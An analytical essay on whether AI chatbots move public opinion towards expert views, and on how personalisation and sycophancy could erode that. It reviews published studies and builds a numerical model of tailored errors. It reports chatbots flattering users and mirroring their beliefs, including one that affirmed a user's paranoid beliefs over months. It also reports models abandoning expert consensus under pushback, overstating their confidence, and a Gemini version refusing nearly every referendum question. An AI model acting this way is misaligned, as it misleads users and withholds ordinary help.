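# Personalised chatbot answers and expert opinion on contested questions

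## The claim that chatbots spread expert opinion, and the objection from personalisation

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. People use them to write, program and look things up. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 42% of American adults used chatbots to search for information, more than for any other purpose.

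Some questions people look up are contested, meaning that the public disagrees about them, whether or not experts do. Examples include whether vaccines cause autism and how a higher minimum wage affects jobs. Several writers argued in 2026 that chatbots will draw the public towards expert opinion on such questions, because they give everyone much the same well-informed answer. The main objection concerns personalisation, which is any change in an answer that comes from information about the user rather than from the question. A chatbot that knows what its user already thinks may repeat those views, including any mistakes.

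### How a text predictor becomes a chatbot

Every chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that produces answers by predicting text. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* describes LLMs as "generative statistical models of human language", which fits how engineers build them. Engineers run the model through an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. A procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the word that really came next would have had a higher probability. After enough rounds, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. To do that well, it has to learn much of what people have written about medicine, economics and everything else, and some of that writing is wrong.

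A model at this stage is poor at answering questions. Given one question, it may continue with five more, because its training text includes lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on human ratings. In the usual method, people see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answer a person would pick, and the developers adjust the LLM until its answers score well on that prediction. Much of a chatbot's helpfulness and politeness comes from this step.

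Chatbots are sycophantic partly because people do not reward an answer only for being true. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or mirroring a user more than the facts warrant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, define it similarly, as a tendency to "excessively agree with, flatter, or validate users". Politeness becomes sycophancy, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026), when a response sacrifices accuracy to follow what the user seems to want to hear.

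After training, everyone who uses a given model uses the same set of numbers, and its answers depend on the text it receives. Two people who type the same question into a new chat therefore get much the same answer, apart from some random variation in wording. Their answers can differ when the model receives other text with the question, such as earlier messages in the conversation, a user profile (a short description of the user's traits and preferences), or material from the product's memory, a feature that keeps facts or summaries from past chats and supplies them to the model later.

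Personalisation and sycophancy overlap, but they are different. A chatbot that explains a drug's side effects in technical terms to a nurse and in plain terms to her patient has personalised its answer without harming either of them. A chatbot that calls every poem a triumph is sycophantic but has personalised nothing, since it would praise anybody's poem. The spread of expert opinion is threatened when a chatbot does both, changing the substance of its answer to suit what the user believes. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) points out that current systems may adapt the form and content of an answer at the same time, so this can happen without anyone intending it.

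### Williams on "technocratising" machines

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, made the optimistic case in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", published on his site Conspicuous Cognition on 3 March 2026. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to this essay. Technocracy is rule by experts, and Williams calls a technology technocratising if it moves influence over public opinion back towards them.

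The word is the counterpart to "democratising", which is what Williams thinks social media has been. His *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025) begins with who gets to speak. The printing press, radio and television each enlarged the audience for information, but a wealthy and well-connected few went on producing most of it. Social media let anyone publish. Williams does not accept the popular story in which algorithms corrupt an otherwise sensible public, because he thinks it underrates how much people want low-quality content in the first place. In the 2026 essay, he adds that online "audiences can shop around for information tailored to their intelligence, personalities, and biases". *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes that essay at some length.

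He expects LLMs to turn out differently, largely for financial reasons. AI companies hope to make their fortunes by selling expert-level intelligence to everybody, and a product that produces partisan or false material undermines that aim and invites lawsuits and bad publicity. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) gives the example of a law firm, which will not pay for a model that garbles case law, however entertaining the result. Vox doubts that a company could easily keep its model accurate for business customers while letting it flatter people at home, because adding a bias to a model tends to make it less useful for work as well.

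If that is right, the answers will be mostly expert-aligned, meaning they match what the relevant experts believe, including how far those experts agree and how sure they are. But good information was available long before chatbots, and plenty of people ignored it, so Williams also needs to explain why people would listen now.

Williams argues that an LLM can apply encyclopaedic knowledge to whatever puzzles a particular person. Someone who distrusts vaccines because of one ingredient can ask about that ingredient, and then about their next worry, whereas a leaflet would say only that "vaccines are safe". The user can keep asking questions without the machine "getting tired or frustrated", a phrase that Hvylya's *Anti-Social Media* quotes from his essay. Human experts, Williams writes in a passage that From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) reproduces, are "often biased,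 partisan, and simply annoying", and their attempts to educate the public can seem condescending. A chatbot doesn't threaten anyone's status in this way. Vox adds that the conversation is usually private, so a person can give up a mistaken belief without losing face.

Williams claims only that chatbots affect politics "at the margin", Hvylya reports. He thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism far more than any change in the supply of information. He likens chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble the facts and explain them to citizens and policymakers. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, he concedes that Lippmann's problem remains, since expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and a public that hears less disagreement may be slower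 to notice the errors.

He grants that sycophancy and personalisation may both "introduce genuine biases" (From Arse to Elbow quotes the sentence) and that an answer may reflect the asker's idiosyncrasies. He still expects LLMs to give people much more reliable information than the sources they would otherwise use.

That comparison may well be correct, but a chatbot can be much more accurate than a social media feed and still be much less accurate with personalisation than without it. There is also some tension with his account of social media, which is partly about people finding information that suits their biases. A chatbot that adapts to its user would give them such information without their having to look for it.

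His evidence has a related weakness. Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative", and Hvylya's *Philosopher Explained How LLMs Could Undo the Damage of a Decade* quotes him as saying that it rests most of all on "my extensive use of LLMs and what I have personally observed". If answers depend on who is asking, the answers one philosopher gets are weak evidence of what other people get.

### Matthews on media that pull people together

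Williams builds on an idea from *Pro-social media*, an early 2026 post by the journalist Dylan Matthews, who sorts communication technologies by their effect on a population's shared sense of reality. Converging technologies narrow the gap between people who began with opposite views, while diverging ones widen it. Printing was diverging because it let sixteenth-century readers compare texts and see where they contradicted one another, and let Protestants spread their case more widely than earlier heretics had. Matthews's best example of a converging technology is American network television between the 1950s and the 1990s, when three channels with similar programmes and similar official sources supplied most of the news.

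Matthews thinks LLMs belong in the same category as television. His opening example is the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration officer shot in her car in Minneapolis in January 2026. Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. Users of X, Musk's social network, asked his chatbot, Grok, which answered that she had not. Matthews reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar replies, which he attributes to the companies training them in much the same way on much the same text.

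Even if chatbots bring people's opinions together, though, those opinions may not match what experts think. Matthews himself says that the television networks drew viewers towards a "limited and slanted consensus", and a chatbot could likewise give everybody the same wrong answer. Williams's argument about incentives is meant to show that the common answer will be a good one, an idea that the Financial Times tested later in March. Matthews's argument is meant to show that there will be a common answer at all, and personalisation challenges that claim first.

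He acknowledges this difficulty, writing that LLMs behave alike for everyone "until you prompt them or give them context". A programmer can use custom instructions to make a model behave very differently from other people's, but he thinks few users do this and that questions with little context will matter more for society. Sycophancy worries him more. He guesses that it becomes dangerous for a minority of users after a great deal of conversation, and that the fear of paying damages is pushing companies to reduce it, but he says he doesn't know.

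Memory makes the guess about context less reliable. Someone who types a single line and has never written a custom instruction may also be sending the model a summary of months of conversation.

### The objection, and a reply

According to Vox, ChatGPT will generally not tell a user in a first conversation that their mother is poisoning them through their car's vents, but it eventually affirmed the paranoid beliefs of one man who had shared them with it for months. Such cases are rare, but Vox thinks answers commonly drift towards the user's own perspective over long exchanges. The fear is that people will live inside "a mirror of their own prejudices", more isolated than in an echo chamber, which at least contains other like-minded people. The Scholarly Kitchen describes the same thing as a loop, in which a person's bias shapes the context, the context shapes the answer, and the answer confirms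 the bias.

Commercial incentives offer less protection here than against plain falsehood. A law firm wants accurate answers from its research tool, but someone chatting about politics may prefer answers that agree with them. An opinion article in the Miami Herald argues that advertising makes this worse because it rewards whatever keeps people coming back. Williams's argument is strongest for errors that would embarrass a company in public. It is weaker for a slight slant in one person's private conversation, which would not embarrass the company.

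A defender of Williams can grant all of this and still deny that it matters much for public opinion. Because people's quirks differ, one user's chatbot may lean a little too far one way and another's too far the other, so the public as a whole need not move away from the experts. Such errors are idiosyncratic, meaning that each departure from the expert position depends on the particular user. Systematic bias, meaning a departure that does not average out across users or across some group of them, would hurt the claim about public opinion.

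The objection and the reply can both be true. Suppose economists' best estimate is that a certain rise in the minimum wage would cost 2% of low-paid jobs. Ana thinks it would cost none and Ben thinks it would cost 4%. A chatbot with no information about them gives both of them the answer 2%. A chatbot that has their views, and moves its answer halfway towards each, gives Ana 1% and Ben 3%. The average of the two answers is still 2%, so the reply is true. The objection is also true, because Ana and Ben each get a wrong figure and no longer get the same one. Williams's comparison still holds too, because if they believe what they read, they end up two points apart instead of four, and both are nearer to the economists' estimate than when they started.

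The average comes out right only because Ana and Ben err by equal amounts in opposite directions. If both had begun at 4%, both would have read 3%, and their errors would not have cancelled. Real users' quirks may also be less individual than they feel. Nautilus' *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* compares users with similar personalities and chat histories to marbles rolling into the same basin, where they reach the same conclusion and each takes it for a personal discovery. On some questions, being right on average is not enough. Kotran describes checking which cold remedies are safe to take with diabetes and blood pressure medicines. Someone else's opposite mistake does not help a patient who gets the wrong answer to that question.

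How much damage a user's quirk does depends on four steps. First, the user has to reveal it, in a question, a passing remark or a settings page. Second, the product has to store it and supply it to the model at the right moment. Storage may alter the quirk. For example, a summary that drops a person's reasoning and keeps only the word "conservative" replaces a private quirk with a label that fits millions of others. Third, the model has to change the substance of its answer and not just the tone. Fourth, the user has to believe the answer, and tailoring might even help at this step. Ana might accept 1% but dismiss 2% as propaganda, and then the less accurate answer would leave her closer to the economists.

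## What it means for a chatbot's answer to agree with experts

Ana's and Ben's errors were easy to measure because the economists in their story had a single best estimate. Real economists often have several, and expertise can't settle some contested questions at all. So what it means for an answer to agree with experts, or to depart from them, depends on the kind of question.

### Three kinds of contested question

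Experts largely agree about vaccine safety, but the public does not. Researchers have studied very large numbers of children and found no link between childhood vaccines and autism. An expert-aligned answer should state this plainly, mention the rare side effects, and convey about as much certainty as doctors have. Giving two sides equal space would misstate what experts believe, even if each side's opinion were reported accurately. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a study of how LLMs vote on policy proposals, lists five topics with a fairly stable expert consensus: vaccination, cutting carbon emissions, the safety of genetically modified organisms, free trade and fluoride in drinking water.

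Most economists expect a strict rent cap to discourage owners from letting homes, but they disagree more about milder schemes. Their assessment also depends on whether the law exempts new buildings and whether the question concerns current tenants or people looking for a flat. An expert-aligned answer includes these conditions and the extent of economists' disagreement.

Tailoring is hard to spot on a contested question. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that rent caps keep families in their homes, and tells a landlord, just as confidently, that the caps shrink the supply of housing. Both answers could cite real economists and studies, and a fact-checker might find nothing to correct, but neither person would learn what economists as a group believe.

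The dispute over abortion is mainly about values. Doctors can say how risky a procedure is, and demographers can estimate how a ban changes the number of abortions. Neither can say whether a woman's claim over her own body outweighs whatever moral claim a fetus has. Moral philosophers work on that question, but someone who rejects their majority view hasn't made a factual error. So there is no expert answer to the central question for a chatbot to contradict, whichever way it leans. It can still get the medicine wrong or present a moral view as a research finding. An expert-aligned answer avoids both mistakes and makes clear that the evidence does not settle the moral question.

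Many political questions are partly about facts and partly about values. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends on how many jobs would be lost and on how much unemployment one would accept in return for higher pay. Economists study the job losses, but they have no special authority on how much unemployment is acceptable. A chatbot could therefore discuss that trade-off differently with different users without making an error, as long as it gave them all the same account of the likely job losses.

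Existing models already treat these questions differently. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested nine large models on a range of topics, using simulated users who were neutral, in favour or against. When asked directly for their opinion, most of the models kept to the scientific consensus regardless of the user's position. On euthanasia, online betting and veganism, nearly all of them took the user's side. The models therefore mirrored users most often on topics that depend largely on values and where there is less expert opinion to contradict.

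When the simulated user argued back, however, some models moved away from the expert consensus even on vaccines, climate change and evolution, though Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly did not. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three openly available models on the same three subjects and found that sceptical questions did not lead them into false balance.

### The Financial Times test

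Williams's evidence that chatbots' answers match expert opinion came mostly from his own use of them. John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, tried to supply better evidence in an article of 28 March 2026. He took his questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views.

According to Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch had each chatbot discuss each of 61 topics several times with simulated users, which were language models playing people. Half of these users were given no political background, and the other half were given personas built from the beliefs of real Americans. He assigned the simulated users to chatbots using YouGov polling on which partisans prefer which chatbot. This matters because a chatbot that only conservatives use cannot moderate anyone on the left.

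Every chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions. According to Burn-Murdoch's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Grok moved most people to the right but drew conservative hardliners towards the centre. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved most people slightly to the left but drew those on the far left towards the centre. On average, hardliners on both sides still moved towards the centre when the chatbot knew their politics. According to a passage quoted in From Arse to Elbow, chatbots "almost never" agreed with claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, which people who post on social media endorse more often than the general population.

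The simulated users did not really change their minds, though. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated the change by averaging the user's opening position with the chatbot's reply, giving the first a weight of 80% and the second 20%:

new view = 0.8 × old view + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Rosen-Birch calls the weighting arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study of machine persuasion published in *Science* in December 2025, but the LLMs in that study had been instructed to persuade the participants. The study compared persuasion strategies and gave no reason to expect a 20% shift from everyone who uses an ordinary chatbot. This criticism seems right, and it means the test cannot show how far chatbots will move public opinion. Measuring that requires human participants, as in DeliberationBench, an experiment that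 measures people's views before and after they talk to a chatbot.

The weighting affects the size of the nudge but not its direction. Suppose views run from 0 to 100, and a user at 90 gets an answer at 50. The formula moves the user to 82. With a weight of only 5% on the answer, the user would move to 88. Burn-Murdoch's finding about direction therefore means that the chatbots' answers were, on average, less extreme than the views of the hardliners who received them.

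A chatbot could tailor its answers a great deal and still pass that test. Suppose two users start at 90 and 10. If the chatbot has no information about them, it answers 50 to both, and the formula moves them to 82 and 18, which shrinks the gap between them from 80 points to 64. If it is given their politics and answers 70 to the first and 30 to the second, they end up at 86 and 14, a gap of 72. Personalisation has undone half of the convergence, yet both users have still moved away from the extremes. Passing the test is therefore evidence against the worst case, in which a chatbot simply repeats hardliners' own views to them, but personalisation could still be preventing much of the convergence.

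Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. That is unfair, since half of the simulated users had political personas and Burn-Murdoch says his result holds after adjusting for sycophancy. The use of simulated users is more open to criticism. As UnHerd points out, language models tend to be agreeable and to favour consensus, so a model playing a hardliner may be more agreeable than a real one. A simulated user also has no long history with the chatbot, whereas a real user may have been giving it hints about their views for months.

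The phrase "moderate and expert-aligned" also treats being moderate and agreeing with experts as the same thing. The blog From Arse to Elbow makes this objection, using climate change as an example. For years the media aired lobbyists alongside scientists for the sake of balance, and the midpoint between them was not what the scientists thought. On vaccines and autism, the experts sit at one end of the scale, so nudging people towards the middle would move anyone who already agreed with the experts away from their view. The blog also questions the scale itself. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky, its author concluded that the survey items exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's.

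The results on conspiracy theories are better evidence for Williams than the results on moderation, because experts have a position on claims such as the vaccine link and the chatbots agreed with it.

### Chatbots against panels of experts

A more direct test is to give chatbots the same questions as experts and compare the answers. An early attempt, *Comparing advice on climate policy*, gave ChatGPT a survey that climate-policy experts around the world had already completed. With a few exceptions, ChatGPT's replies were informative and of high quality, and they were less biased than those of experts from particular disciplines.

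Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, made a much larger comparison in economics. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks leading economists how far they agree with a policy statement, on a five-step scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Gürdal and Torul collected 885 of these statements from 2011 to January 2026, with almost 46,000 individual responses, and put the statements to 15 models from five companies. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to choose a step on the scale, give its reasons in a sentence or two and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The models received no information about any user, so the study measures unpersonalised answers. However, telling the models to answer as economists may have produced better answers than most people get.

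The share of questions on which a model chose the economists' most common answer ranged from 45.2% for Grok 4.1 to 64.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Individual panel members chose that answer only 52.4% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models. All but one of the models chose an answer within one step of the most common one at least 85% of the time.

A model can match the most common answer without being expert-aligned. If 40% of economists agree with a statement, 30% are uncertain and 30% disagree, a model that answers "agree" is scored as fully correct, even though its answer doesn't show that most of the panel did not agree. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge this limitation, which matters most where experts are split. The models also did worst on those statements, and their errors grew as the economists' answers became more spread out and as more economists chose "uncertain". The models appeared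 to do worse on recent statements too, but about three quarters of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul allowed for how divided the panel was.

Their explanation is that the answer to a settled question appears over and over in a model's training text, but the text gives no such clear signal on an open one. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) similarly argues that chatbots usually give the mainstream answer to scientific questions because mainstream work dominates technical writing online. When the researchers asked about an unusual signal in gravitational-wave detectors, they got bland descriptions of how such detectors work and some bizarre suggestions. The models lacked background knowledge that people working on the experiment have, such as the fact that nobody can turn the detectors to face another way.

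An expert-aligned answer must also express about as much confidence as the experts do, and the models did less well on this. Gürdal and Torul report an average confidence of 7.5 out of 10 for the models and 5.8 for the economists. The economists answered "uncertain" in 21% of cases and gave no opinion in another 18%, while the models answered "uncertain" in 12.5%. The economists also strongly agreed with a statement 13% of the time, which the models almost never did. The models' answers clustered around plain agreement, which made settled questions harder to tell from open ones.

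Some models were better than others at lowering their confidence on statements that divided the economists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence noticeably, while Grok 4.1 hardly did. In the most disputed areas of finance and macroeconomics, the models' average accuracy fell below 40% while their confidence stayed high, which misinforms people about open questions even when the answers aren't personalised.

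### Leans that reach every user

A model-wide lean is a departure from expert opinion that a model shows to every user, so it does not average out as Ana's and Ben's errors did. Showing that a model has such a lean requires comparing its answers with an expert position, but most of the research compares them with something else.

Studies of political bias usually compare models with parties or voters. *Large Means Left* (2025) gave several models a questionnaire that helps Germans choose a party. All the Llama and Mistral models leaned left, and the lean grew with size, from an average score of 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to 22% for the largest. In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) suggests that the cause is partly the training text, much of which comes from educated professionals with left-liberal views, and partly the later training on human ratings. But a position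 left of the parties' midpoint may still match expert opinion, because on a question of fact the experts may also be left of it.

The political lean also depends on how researchers measure it. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a policy questionnaire that Swiss politicians fill in before elections. The models clustered left of the centre of parliament, and their country of origin made no detectable difference. Barmettler then gave nine leading models short official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. A version of Gemini refused nearly every time. Most of the other eight agreed most closely with centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

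Two of the models seemed to reject proposals mainly because they involved change. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler suggests that models may support progressive principles but be less likely to support a specific bill that comes with costs. Since left-wing parties propose more changes, a model that tends to reject change agrees with them less often, even if its views haven't moved to the right.

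Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo in Canada tested this preference for existing arrangements directly. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives an example from their study. A political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would lose 1% of the emissions savings, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Across 28,800 responses, six chatbots advised keeping existing plans about 70% of the time and adopting new ones 34% of the time.

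Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, so the models share this reluctance to recommend change. It is not always a mistake, because changing a policy has its own drawbacks and a policy that has lasted may have merit. But people show the same bias, and the models seem to show it more strongly. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models were more likely than human participants to recommend doing nothing, even when acting might have helped more people. In University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes advises users to ask a chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

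A chatbot can have the same tendency with every user and still give different users different answers. In another part of the Waterloo study, chatbots were about four times as likely to suggest an electric car when the simulated user's old car was electric, though the researchers treat this result as tentative. This looks like personalisation, but the errors would not cancel out across users. Most drivers own petrol cars, so a chatbot that recommends each driver's current type of car would push most of them towards petrol.

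Language can have a similar effect. Barmettler found that Meta's Llama voted yes on 65% of the referendums when asked in German and 94% when asked the same questions in Italian. That lean would affect every Italian speaker who used the model.

Accurate answers can also be politically slanted through what they emphasise. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which came in a default version, a deliberately liberal version and a deliberately conservative version. The participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether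 strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The deliberately liberal summaries had about twice the effect. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound for someone who often asks chatbots for facts. Even that may be too strong for the default summaries, whose effect was not detectable among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Because the comparison was with Wikipedia, it does not show whether Wikipedia or the summaries were closer to what historians think.

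Some leans do not fit on a left–right scale. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide up the social budgets of Spain and Germany, and all four departed from the real budgets in much the same way. Models trained on people's writing tend to learn what people write about most, and the study attributes the shared departures to public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get far more attention than pensions and routine health spending.

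### Whether experts are the right standard

Experts are sometimes wrong, as *From Delegates to Trustees* warns alongside its list of consensus topics. Page gives the example of Didier Raoult, a French scientist who insisted in 2020 that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, worked against COVID-19. His first study did not assign the treatment at random and left out several treated patients who had done badly. His second described 80 treated patients and had no control group. Raoult answered critics by pointing to his scientific status, and few people outside his field could assess his claims. Page asked ChatGPT a neutral question about the drug and got a clear answer in plain English. He expects AI to reduce experts' "intellectual market power", meaning the attention and influence they gain because their audience cannot easily check what they say.

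However, a chatbot could correct Raoult because other researchers had published their objections. When a whole field is mistaken, a chatbot has far fewer objections to draw on. Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and many were slow to believe Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who blamed a bacterium. A chatbot trained on the medical writing of 1980 would probably have given everyone the wrong explanation. From Arse to Elbow argues more generally that LLMs repeat conventional wisdom, so they will be wrong wherever experts currently are, and some opinions that now look fringe may turn out to be right.

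The fact that experts are sometimes wrong is a good reason for a chatbot to report doubts and minority views, but a poor reason to tailor the facts to the user, whose existing opinion is rarely the right correction. In 1980, an ulcer patient who happened to suspect a bacterium would have got a truer answer from a chatbot that agreed with its users than from doctors, but a patient who blamed spicy food would have got an answer no better than the doctors' and perhaps worse.

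Agreement also depends on which experts the chatbot is compared with. All 15 models in Gürdal and Torul's study matched American economists more often than European ones, by about three percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the models were also slightly more likely to agree with a Nobel laureate than with another panel member answering the same question. These differences are small, but if a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, everyone who asks gets the same slight lean towards some experts over others.

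A larger problem with uniformity is that it hides disagreement. On average, any two models in the study gave the same answer to a statement 69% of the time, compared with 39% for any two economists. On the third of statements that divided the economists most, the figures were 61% and 31%. Whether the two models came from the same company made little difference, so someone who asks a second chatbot for another opinion will often get the same answer. Barmettler found much the same in Swiss politics, where leading models resembled one another more than politicians within a single party do, and calls the apparent choice between products a "diversity illusion".

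Personalisation would make the answers vary more, but it would not restore the missing variety, which comes from weighing the evidence differently. Two economists who disagree about the minimum wage have usually done this, and an outsider can learn something by asking why they disagree. A chatbot that gives Ana and Ben different figures is only reflecting what each of them already believed.

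## When errors tailored to users cancel out and when they add up

The errors in Ana's and Ben's answers cancelled because Ana and Ben were equally wrong in opposite directions and the chatbot tailored its answers equally to both. This will rarely be true of real users. A simple formula helps to show which differences matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published finding. It treats an answer as a point on a scale from 0 to 100, which suits an estimate of job losses much better than an answer about abortion.

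### The parts of an answer

The answer *a* that a chatbot gives to one user is:

a = e + m + λ(b − e) + noise

Here *e* is the expert position and *m* is the model-wide lean, which is the same for every user. A model that puts every estimate 5 points too high has an *m* of 5. The user's view before asking is *b*, so *b* − *e* is the user's error. The degree of tailoring, λ (lambda), is the share of the distance from *e* to *b* that the answer moves towards the user's view. Leaving aside *m* and noise, the answer is *e* when λ is 0, halfway between *e* and *b* when λ is 0.5, *b* when λ is 1, and beyond *b* when λ is above 1. Noise is random variation, such as the difference between two replies to the same question.

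λ can also be negative, which means that the answer moves away from the user. That sounds perverse, but Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, describe a company that would want it. The company wants its model to look as reliable as advertised, and users can't tell how reliable it is on their subject. If users check answers at a constant rate, the company does best by exaggerating, presumably because an adviser with surprising news seems to know more. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often, it does better by shading some answers towards what they already believe. The size of the effect depends on how reliable the model is on the subject, so one chatbot may have a different λ for tax than for vaccines.

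Suppose five users hold views of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the experts are at 50, with no lean, no noise and λ = 0.5. The users then get answers of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The average answer is 50, which matches the experts, but the individual answers are off by an average of 12 points. Without tailoring, all five users would have read 50.

Noise also cancels out, more reliably as the number of users grows. If random variation typically shifts an answer by 10 points, the average of 100 independent answers is typically off by 1 point, and the average of 10,000 by a tenth of a point. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the same effect in advice from several sources, where random errors tend to offset one another, especially if the opinions are uncorrelated. But even a weak correlation limits this cancelling. If the errors in any two users' answers had a correlation of 0.1, the average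 would typically stay about 3 points off, however many users there were.

The chatbot's lean never cancels out, and asking a different company's chatbot helps only if its lean is different. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably overstate how much the models' leans have in common, because forecasters can err together without sharing a bias, as when two excellent forecasters both give an event a 10% chance and it happens.

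### From answers to beliefs

The Financial Times test gave a chatbot's answer a weight of 20%. With any weight *w* in place of that figure, its formula becomes:

new view = (1 − w) × b + w × a

Research on advice often treats people's revisions as a weighted average of this kind. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured the weights. As part of a university course assignment, 69 people forecast figures such as the number of applications to a city grant programme, saw a recommended number and then revised their forecasts. When the number was labelled as coming from a personal AI assistant, participants gave it a weight of 0.55 with all rounds pooled, or 0.41 with each participant counted equally. They gave a human expert's number about the same weight. When a second AI recommendation appeared alongside the personal assistant's, the weight on the personal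 assistant's number was 0.28. People probably hold their political views more firmly than their forecasts of grant applications, so *w* may well be smaller on a contested question.

The two formulas together show what happens to the gap between two users. The expert position and the lean drop out, because both users get them, which leaves (ignoring noise):

new gap = old gap × [1 − w(1 − λ)]

The part in square brackets is the convergence factor. The outermost of the five users start 80 points apart. With w = 0.2, their gap changes as follows:

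| Degree of tailoring (λ) | Convergence factor | New gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 72 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 80 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 88 |

Tailoring therefore weakens convergence well before it causes divergence. People move further apart only when λ is above 1, which requires the chatbot to be more extreme than its user in the user's own direction. An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) fits this pattern. Making a chatbot more sycophantic reduced convergence but did not produce divergence.

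If the model has no lean, each user's distance from the experts shrinks by the same factor. Tailoring reduces that correction by a fraction λ if the user gives tailored and untailored answers the same weight.

The weights may differ, though, since a user like Ana may trust a tailored answer more. The benefit depends on the product w(1 − λ), so a chatbot that goes halfway towards its users needs twice the weight to do as much good, and one that goes four fifths of the way needs five times the weight. A chatbot that adapts only its style keeps λ at zero and may still raise *w*. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) used roughly this kind of personalisation. A separate program predicted which news sources and rhetorical style each participant preferred, and the LLM's message drew on those predictions.

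A null result is hard to interpret because the factor can equal 1 either when people ignore the chatbot (w = 0) or when the chatbot tells them what they already think (λ = 1). In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants took advice from an LLM, from another person or from nobody before deciding how much to donate. The LLM came to resemble the people it advised by accommodating their perspective, and final donations did not differ between the three conditions. Participants may have ignored the advice, or it may have given them little reason to change their minds.

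Users' views can also converge without becoming more accurate. If the model leans by 20 points, an untailored chatbot draws all five users towards 70, and the gap between the outermost two still shrinks to 64.

### How individual errors become systematic bias

Averaged over many users, so that the noise disappears, the error in the answers is:

average error = m + average of λ(b − e)

Individual errors cancel when the second part is zero. They can fail to cancel because the public as a whole is wrong, or because the chatbot tailors more to some users than to others. They can also cancel across the whole population but add up within a group. The table compares these cases with the original one, using the same five users and no lean. In the last column, the users at 10 and 30 form one group, those at 70 and 90 form another, and the chatbot tailors its answers to each group's average view.

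| User's view | Experts at 50, λ = 0.5 | Experts at 60, λ = 0.5 | Experts at 50, λ = 0.6 below 50 and 0.2 above | Experts at 50, λ = 0.5 towards group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 35 | 26 | 35 |
| 30 | 40 | 45 | 38 | 35 |
| 50 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 60 | 65 | 54 | 65 |
| 90 | 70 | 75 | 58 | 65 |
| Average answer | 50 | 55 | 45.2 | 50 |
| Average size of error | 12 | 13 | 9.6 | 12 |

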